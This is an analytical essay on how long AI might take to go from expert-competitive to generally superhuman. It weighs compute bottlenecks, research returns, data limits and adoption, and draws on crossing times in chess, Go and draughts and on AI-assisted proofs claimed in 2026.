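AI research needs chips to test ideas. If a company multiplies its AI researchers but not its chips, most of the researchers may end up waiting for experiments to run. Better research taste can partly make up for the shortage of chips, but sceptics believe that ideas must eventually be tested in large, expensive training runs.

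The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, a company minimising its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ per cent. If σ is zero, the ratio stays fixed, just as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry whatever drivers cost. If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarce input limits what the plentiful one can achieve.

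A standard formula for research effort, with equal weight on chips *K* and researchers *L*, is:

effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With the chips fixed, more researchers multiply the effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

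In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case means for a company that automates its research with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher, because chips account for part of the research effort. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

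Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, the companies used so much more of it per employee that the share of wages in their costs fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are strong substitutes. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at nearly their size needed more computing every year, and its price rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing, they got a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments.

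Neither estimate deserves much trust. Both rest on 27 data points, one for each company and year. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of its research and development computing going to experiments. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls their earlier results inconclusive.

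In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use the middle case, a σ of 1. They estimate that chips account for about two thirds of research spending, so fixing the number of chips leaves only a third of the returns. An explosion then requires an *r* above 3 before this correction. Their figures for OpenAI imply an *r* slightly below 1 before the correction and about 0.3 after it. They warn that the true returns may be higher, because their measures leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly.

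An *r* of 0.3 would lengthen the gap a great deal. In the growth model used earlier for automated research, with an initial speed-up of 8, ten doublings of software efficiency would take about 20 months, compared with six at *r* = 0.8. Twenty-four doublings, the equivalent of three years of recent AI progress, would take more than a century without new chips. In practice companies would keep adding chips, and progress would slow to the pace at which they add them. A low *r* is a much stronger reason than Amdahl's law to expect a long gap, provided that the upper threshold is many doublings away.

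Those who expect a short gap answer that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. The ratio between the two stays the same, so σ stops mattering and an *r* above 1 is again enough. This holds if the experiments use models of a fixed ability. But if researchers have to test ideas on the best current model, better algorithms also make that model more capable, a full-scale test takes as much compute as before, and the company can run no more of them.

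It therefore matters whether small experiments predict what happens at full scale. OpenAI's success in forecasting some of GPT-4's properties from far smaller models suggests that they can. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate leaves the conditions for an intelligence explosion unchanged. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and those who argue for an explosion have so far asserted that it will, without showing it.

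Small experiments may miss much of the progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Gundlach and others that better algorithms for initial training made small models 1.5 times as efficient each year, and the largest models 2.5 times. Over five years these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold, so small experiments would have missed most of the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of changes that work best at large scale may account for much of the measured improvement. But researchers may have found such methods because their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find different methods.

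Davidson points out that rising computing power has not let companies run more experiments at the scale of their best models, because those models grew at the same time. If software improved quickly without more of these experiments, holding the number of chips fixed may slow progress less than the σ near zero implies. Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a similar experiment as missing evidence.

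### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first and each later one takes longer. His evidence comes from fields other than AI. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that slow innovation in one sector can hold back others that depend on it.

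He anticipates the objection that AIs doing research would be different. He agrees that they could remember far more of the existing literature, but argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, not in the people who work on them. Like human researchers, an AI would find the easy improvements first.

All this can be true without making the gap long. Thorstad's best-documented case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace by increasing its research effort 18-fold. Effort doubled a little over four times while capacity doubled about 21 times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, yet *r* was far above 1. This did not cause an explosion because the chips were not doing the research, whereas better AI software would supply more researchers.

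So the existence of diminishing returns tells us little about the length of the gap, and their size in AI research is uncertain. Thorstad accepts that they may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and getting from expert level to the level of the best experts may require no more than that. His argument is strongest against the prospect of a machine as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

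Thorstad argues persuasively that the optimists have given little evidence for sustained growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Fast growth also often ends. A 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

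Thorstad also cites work showing that exponentially growing computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. How slow these gains are depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player whose rating rises steadily improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. A steady gain can also take a machine from the level of ordinary experts to that of the champion quickly if the two levels are close.

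Cunningham and colleagues combine the returns to research with AI's contribution to it in one test. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single score. Their test asks whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in chips or human staff. It multiplies three numbers and checks whether the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, which they put at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year
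- the points gained on the index when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient, about 6.5
- the extra research effort that each point brings

The last number has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the available evidence suggested that AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have required roughly a ninefold gain overall. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the benefit per point is rising, so AI could pass the test later. They describe the calculation as very rough.

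### Skills that take years of trial

A drug trial may need years to show whether patients live longer, and a company may take as long to find out that a reorganisation was a mistake. If AI can become good at such work only by trying things and waiting for the results, thinking faster won't help it much.

Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, which can be slow. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, he and Kapoor think of progress as a "ladder of generality", in which people have to turn each advance into products and use them widely before AI can become more general. On this view, even a perfect automated laboratory would lack some of the knowledge needed to reach the upper threshold, because that knowledge comes from deployment.

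*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition of a bottleneck, following the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power could grow without limit, people would remain necessary only if at least one essential physical task was impossible to automate. If computing power is limited, a task that is very expensive to automate would be enough to keep people necessary. The model is about economic growth and physical labour, which Aguirre's thresholds leave out, so it is relevant to the gap only where AI needs physical work to acquire intellectual skills.

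AI's need for new real-world results is easy to overstate, because the upper threshold compares AI with human experts, who also have to wait for trials. An AI could design drug trials as well as the best medical researcher long before anyone had tested its drugs. Slow trials certainly delay cures, but they delay the AI's skill only if it needs more real-world results than existing records contain.

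It is unclear whether it does, since today's AI usually needs far more examples than a manager sees in a career. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could overcome a shortage of data relatively smoothly by generating their own through practice in simulations and in the real world. This has worked in games and mathematics, where simulators and proof checkers are exact. It remains unproven for medicine and management, since an AI can learn from a simulated company only what the simulation's designers already understand about companies. Practice in the real world could go faster if thousands of copies worked at once. Ten thousand copies, each running a real project for a year, would gather 10,000 projects' worth of experience, but 10,000 employers would first have to take them on.

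Cunningham and colleagues model this problem by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so they can accelerate without the broad ones if further gains in software efficiency do less and less for skills that depend on scarce data. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics but still be mediocre at messier work, and the gap would remain.

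They also describe how the gap might close. While searching for ways to raise its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover how to learn continually and from very few examples. No one knows whether it would, and the disagreement about the gap's length depends heavily on the answer.

### Slow progress or slow adoption

Many arguments for a slow transition are about adoption, which is not part of the gap. If a system matches the best radiologists in 2030 but hospitals don't let it work alone until 2045, it still crossed the threshold for radiology in 2030.

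Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from the development of products, their early use, and the slow adaptation of people and institutions. When they write of "decades", they mean the whole sequence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that a long causal chain separates new capabilities from effects on society, and that this would hold even if AI improved itself. Their central claim is therefore compatible with a short gap between the two thresholds. The subtitle of another of their essays, listed on their newsletter's home page, denies that any capability threshold will have sudden impacts, which is also compatible with a short gap.

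In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, sets out a worldview and deliberately leaves many counter-arguments unanswered, so it supports a long gap in capability less strongly than it supports slow change in society.

Adoption has been slow by some measures. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that more advanced AI would spread as slowly, and also rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. Even if the executives are right about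 their firms, the survey doesn't measure how fast AI itself is improving.

Slow adoption lengthens the gap only when it holds back the development of AI. If hospitals and companies won't let AI make important decisions, developers can't learn from the results. Slow adoption also reduces sales, which help pay for chips and attract investors. Local opposition can also stop the construction of data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. They expect even minor obstacles to deployment to slow revenue and further scaling if AI still depends on more computing power. A company that could improve its models on the chips it already owned would be much less affected by these delays.

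## How long AI took to cross the human range in single fields

AI has gone from beginner level to beyond the best humans in several single fields, most of them games. These histories are the nearest thing to direct evidence about the time between the two thresholds. The *human range* at a task is the span of performance between an ordinary person and the best in the world. How long AI takes to cross it depends partly on its width, which people disagree about.

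### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, because they have the same kind of brain. People usually picture the two at opposite ends of the scale. Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's picture in *Superintelligence*. If this picture is right, AI that improves at a steady pace will spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it very quickly. The time between expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI would be shorter still, since it covers only the upper part of the range.

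The rival claim is that the range is wide, because people with similar brains can perform very differently. A chess master beats a beginner almost every time, and most adults would never prove an important new theorem however long they tried. If the range is wide, steadily improving AI would take a long time to go from the level of an ordinary person to that of an expert, and perhaps as long again to reach the level of a champion.

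The two claims are partly about different things, since Yudkowsky compares the designs of minds and the rival claim compares what people can do after very unequal amounts of practice. A similar distinction applies to machines. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within 24 hours by playing against itself, but researchers had needed decades to develop a method that could do this. The time between the two thresholds includes any time researchers spend looking for methods. If they already have the right method when AI reaches expert level, a single training run might be enough to reach the second threshold.

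### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several fields.

| Field | Start | End | Years between | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 (1961 at the latest) | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 | 13 years, to perfect play in 2007 |
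| Chess | Beginner, 1957 or earlier | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 | At least 14 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 | At least 3 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 | At least 2 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2010s | Trained person, 2010s | 3 | Not measured |

In all four games AI took about two decades or more to cross the human range, which fits a wide range better than a narrow one. AI also spent less time below the range than inside it. The first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, and according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), draughts programs took less than ten years to get from the first attempt to beginner level. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's picture than it looks, because nobody can rate a program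 until it can play a complete game, so the time below the range leaves out whatever researchers had to learn before that point.

The dates for StarCraft, a real-time war game, are uncertain at both ends. The "beginner" of 1998 was the game's built-in opponent, which had information that a normal player lacks, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The same study describes the end of the period as a high professional level, whereas a table by Korzekwa (2020) labels it "superhuman". These two labels fall at opposite ends of the gap between expert-competitive and superhuman AI.

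The crossing time for photographs is unusually short, at three years, but it covers only the distance from an untrained person to a trained one. The test, ImageNet, uses a thousand categories, including many breeds of dog, and people do badly at first largely because they don't know the categories. The three years therefore show how fast AI made up for a little human training, not the time from expert level to beyond the best human.

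For some skills, the lower part of the human range hardly exists. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the retina. An ordinary person can't make this diagnosis, so the useful comparison is between AI and doctors of different ability.

### How long chess programs stayed at expert level

Chess has the best records because players have ratings. On the Elo system, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

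1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, ten times the opponent's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, the average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014.

A 1957 chess program was rated about 800. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's 2851, which was then the human record. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a 1984 rating of 1631 for the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. If we assume steady improvement from either the 1957 rating or the more reliable 1984 one, we can estimate when programs passed the other levels.

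| | Estimate from 1957 | Estimate from 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Average player (1500) | 1973 | 1982 |
| Professional (2200) | 1990 | 1994 |
| Above every human (2902) | 2006 | 2006 |
| Time from average to professional | 16 years | 12 years |
| Time from professional to above every human | 16 years | 12 years |

Chess programs were therefore expert-competitive for roughly 12 to 16 years before they were superhuman, about as long as they had taken to get from average to professional level. The Swedish list covers programs on ordinary computers and rates them mostly by their games against each other, so the comparison with human ratings is approximate, and so are these durations.

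Specialised machines were ahead of the programs on that list. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before any program on the list had a higher rating than the best human. AI Impacts does not count this as the crossing, since winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Counting it would shorten the expert period, unless specialised machines had also reached professional level earlier.

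At first the programs were only slightly better than the best humans. Rybka's lead of 51 points over Kasparov implied an expected score of 57 per cent. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, which was 676 points above the human record and implied an expected score of 98 per cent. If the lead had grown at a constant rate between those dates, it would have reached 400 points by about 2014, eight years after programs passed the best human.

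Aguirre's upper threshold requires AI only to match or exceed the best experts, so AI reached it in chess in 2006. The AI Futures Project's rule for superintelligence would put the date much later, because it requires AI to exceed the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If we use rating points instead of standard deviations, with 2882 for the best human and 2200 for the median professional, a program needs a rating of 2882 + 2 × 682 = 4246. After 14 years of superhuman play, the best program was ahead of the best human by about half of the required 1364 points.

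### Why the last step in Go was shorter

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a European professional, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 2017. Go programs therefore went from beating a professional to surpassing all humans in at most about two years, compared with more than a decade in chess.

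One reason is that DeepMind put far more effort into the problem than anyone had before. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stresses how much hardware contributed to AlphaGo's strength, and notes that rival teams were much smaller, with only one or two people working on Go at Facebook. DeepMind also combined deep neural networks with search in a way that worked much better than earlier methods. Zen19X, one of the strongest rival programs, briefly ranked at about 7 dan on an online server in January 2016, which is the level of a very strong amateur.

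Someone who knew only the slow progress before 2015 would probably have predicted a long expert period, like the one in chess. A long crossing can therefore end with a very short final step if a new method or a large investment arrives near the end.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

AI has progressed even faster in mathematics, the most recent case. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That was enough for a silver medal, although the systems took up to three days on some problems and the students have nine hours in total. In 2025 several systems reached gold-medal standard. The timeline for Lean, a proof-checking language, includes a gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, which both wrote their proofs in Lean.

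Olympiad medallists are exceptional teenagers rather than research mathematicians. The problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 are closer to research. When Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI made the corrections after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise, since a perfect model would still have scored 58 per cent if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to solve.

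Someone already knows the answer to every problem in such a test, so a perfect score doesn't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians. New results are better evidence, and AI companies and their staff have claimed many since September 2026. By 4 December the main claims had reached very different stages of checking:

| Claim | Announced | Checks so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean and outsiders' own checkers accept the proof | Full review, and whether it answers the original question |
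| 722 mathematics papers (OpenAI) | October | About 45 per cent came with some Lean code | Systematic checks; OpenAI has retracted three papers |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Levent Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Lean specialists certified both statement and proof | Human understanding and publication |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | No known check by outsiders | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

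The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. An internal system found the proof using the 10,000 agents mentioned earlier. The agents settled on a solution after 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*.

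Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run the proof through their own checkers and that it passed. But a checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it, and Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's proof answers the original question. This is probably partly because OpenAI's fluid breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but many mathematicians wanted to know how a fluid behaves without one. On 20 November Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million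 dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, had written in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled".

The paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster claims the stronger result, a breakdown without any outside force, but this claim is the least certain of the four. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the team had not yet released the numerical certificate, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* found that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

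OpenAI's 722 papers also need caution. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, explains that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone can rely on it, and that nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. The three retracted papers contained a sign error and came without Lean code.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

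The evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger than the newsletter report mentioned earlier. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
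2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Alpöge's code also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland's records at MIT include checks of that version, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another claimed proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had developed without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

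In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the Riemann proof as "found and formally verified", but expected understanding it to be arduous. The institute awards a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that it had not decided what to do about this proof, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports him saying that no human yet fully understands it. These reservations are about the proof's value to mathematicians and who deserves credit, and they give little reason to doubt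 that the hypothesis is true.

AI's share of the achievement is less clear. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he has not mastered. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP before he had seen a manuscript that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof. So an expert working with AI, rather than AI alone, did something that the best experts had failed to do for 167 years.

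In July 2025 the best model failed about 95 per cent of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. Sixteen months later AI had contributed most of the difficult steps to a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof means that AI is now better than the best mathematicians at proving theorems, AI spent at most about 16 months at expert level. But one success may not mean that. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion years before any program on the Swedish list had a higher rating than the best human. Mathematicians have no such rating to show whether AI now consistently outperforms them.

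Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which questions are worth asking, build theories and explain why results are true. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", which is a narrower claim than saying it is the best at mathematics. The Clay Institute considers human understanding a large part of the purpose of its prizes, and a proof of 17 million lines gives people little understanding.

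### From single fields to nearly all of them

In most of these fields, results are unusually easy to check. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls such a checker "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". The short expert periods in Go and mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how long the period will last in work such as management or diplomacy, where results are hard to check.

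The choice of fields also makes the typical crossing look faster than it is. We can measure a crossing only where AI has finished one. This leaves out the slowest fields, where AI is still within or below the human range.

The 49 years that chess took also depended on hardware and money. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared two versions of the program Stockfish at different time limits. It attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in chess ratings to more computing power, and the rest to better algorithms. If computers had never got faster, chess would have taken much longer. But for most of those 49 years chess attracted only a tiny fraction of the money that companies now spend on AI, so that period may be far too long as a guide to the future.

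AI might cross the human range quickly in each field but at different times. Suppose it takes two years to go from expert level to surpassing the best experts in each of eight fields, and it reaches expert level in a new field every 18 months. It becomes expert in the first field in year 0, the fifth in year 6 and the seventh in year 9, then surpasses the best experts in the seventh in year 11. If seven of eight counts as nearly all, the gap is 11 years under Aguirre's 2024 definition, counting from year 0, and five under his 2025 definition, counting from year 6. If AI instead became expert in all eight fields at once, the gap would be two years under either definition.

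In the chess era, people had little reason to expect AI to improve in different fields together, since a better chess program was no better at anything else. A general-purpose model such as Claude might improve across fields together, but only if training on checkable tasks also improves its other work, which is still an open question.

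## Whether uneven skills blur the thresholds or soon even out

In the autumn of 2026 Claude supplied key steps of a proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. But the best AI agents fail more than a third of their attempts at everyday tasks in ShellBench, a test based on more than 10 million real interactions with agents. Each agent must work through emails, calendars, receipts, outdated notes and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5 per cent of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but in three identical runs of each task, it succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks.

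If AI stays this uneven, it may reach expert level in some fields many years before others, and no single date will separate one stage from the next. If its weak skills soon catch up with its strong ones, both thresholds will be fairly sharp and the time between them will be short.

### Objections to the thresholds

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues that researchers should stop aiming for generality. It begins by denying that human intelligence is general. It argues that evolution made people good at whatever their survival required, and that they don't notice how much else they are bad at. It even denies that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess, because he is good only compared with other people, and it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

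Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain is general, they argued, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

The paper then tests definitions of AGI against three requirements: the goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent, and progress must be possible to assess. A system that performs well at everything computable isn't feasible because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method works best on every problem. A definition that treats the human range of skills as "general" is inconsistent. Assessing whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work requires an ever-growing list of tests.

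Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to perform better than general ones, because training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. AlphaFold, for example, made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins by specialising in that task.

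These objections apply more to the word "general" than to Aguirre's thresholds. He counts only intellectual tasks that people do, which are a tiny part of everything computable, so the no-free-lunch theorem hardly applies. Specialisation isn't much of an obstacle either. A company could send each job to the specialist system that handles it best, and the collection would be generally superhuman if it matched the best experts at nearly everything. The objection about assessment is stronger, because nobody has a complete list of intellectual tasks to check "nearly all" against.

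The proposed measure is useful for thinking about the gap. If a system is already expert at most tasks and can learn the rest at the same time, the gap lasts as long as the system takes to match the best experts at the task it learns most slowly. But the definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence sets no minimum speed, so a system that needed ten years to master management would still qualify.

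Another objection is that human level is a poor proxy for the abilities that matter. AI might speed up research, transform the economy or become dangerous while it is still worse than people at many things, by using one skill to make up for another. The first chess programs to beat the champions probably had worse intuition than a grandmaster but calculated further ahead. Similarly, an AI with poor taste in research might test every promising idea at once. Such substitution would shorten the gap, since AI could match the best experts' results in a field without all of their skills. But it can also leave hidden weaknesses. Go programs that could beat the best professionals had blind spots that intermediate players could exploit once they knew of them.

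### One scale for people and machines

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, ran into the problem of uneven skills when it tried to rank people and models together. It used a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that works out models' abilities and tests' difficulty from scores on many benchmarks, and it entered groups of people as though they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person appeared more capable than the experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, while generalists and experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Once the lab removed eight benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones, the order made sense:

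| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On this scale, experts score 1.99 points above the average person and 1.99 points below the top performers. The leading models rose from the average person's level to the experts' between late 2022 and 2025. If they continue at the same pace, the lab expects them to reach the top performers' level by October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The gap between the two thresholds would then be two to three years.

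That estimate applies only to closed technical questions, and it relies on few human scores. The top performers' level is based on two results, 90 per cent by a three-time Olympiad gold medallist on a test of competition mathematics and 90 per cent by the best player on a geography test. Two samples of experts with doctoral training scored 81 and 70 per cent on the same set of science questions, so even the expert level is uncertain. Most importantly, the lab got its single scale by removing benchmarks on which people and AI find different things difficult, so the estimate can't be used to predict how long AI will take to catch up where it is weakest.

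The thresholds are still worth keeping. Aguirre's reason was that they roughly mark changes in AI's effects on society, and uneven skills don't remove those changes. When AI matches the experts in one profession, they can still check its work, and many of them could retrain for another skilled job. Once it matches experts in most professions, retraining is much less promising. If it surpasses the best experts at nearly everything, hardly anyone will be able to tell whether its advice is good. These situations differ even if nobody can say exactly when one becomes the next. Uneven skills are a good reason to give a range of dates for each threshold and to say which tasks AI still can't do.

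### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

How long AI's skills stay uneven depends largely on whether training on checkable tasks also makes it better at judgement, choosing questions and long, messy projects. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this difference are still odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

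Mathematics is a good place to look for such carry-over because AI has improved so quickly at proofs. In *Mathematics is more than proof*, an essay that Patel quotes, Toby Ord grants that AI is starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Patel accepts that AI has progressed more in the parts of mathematics that involve the most checking, such as finding counterexamples, than in inventing theories, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord finds missing.

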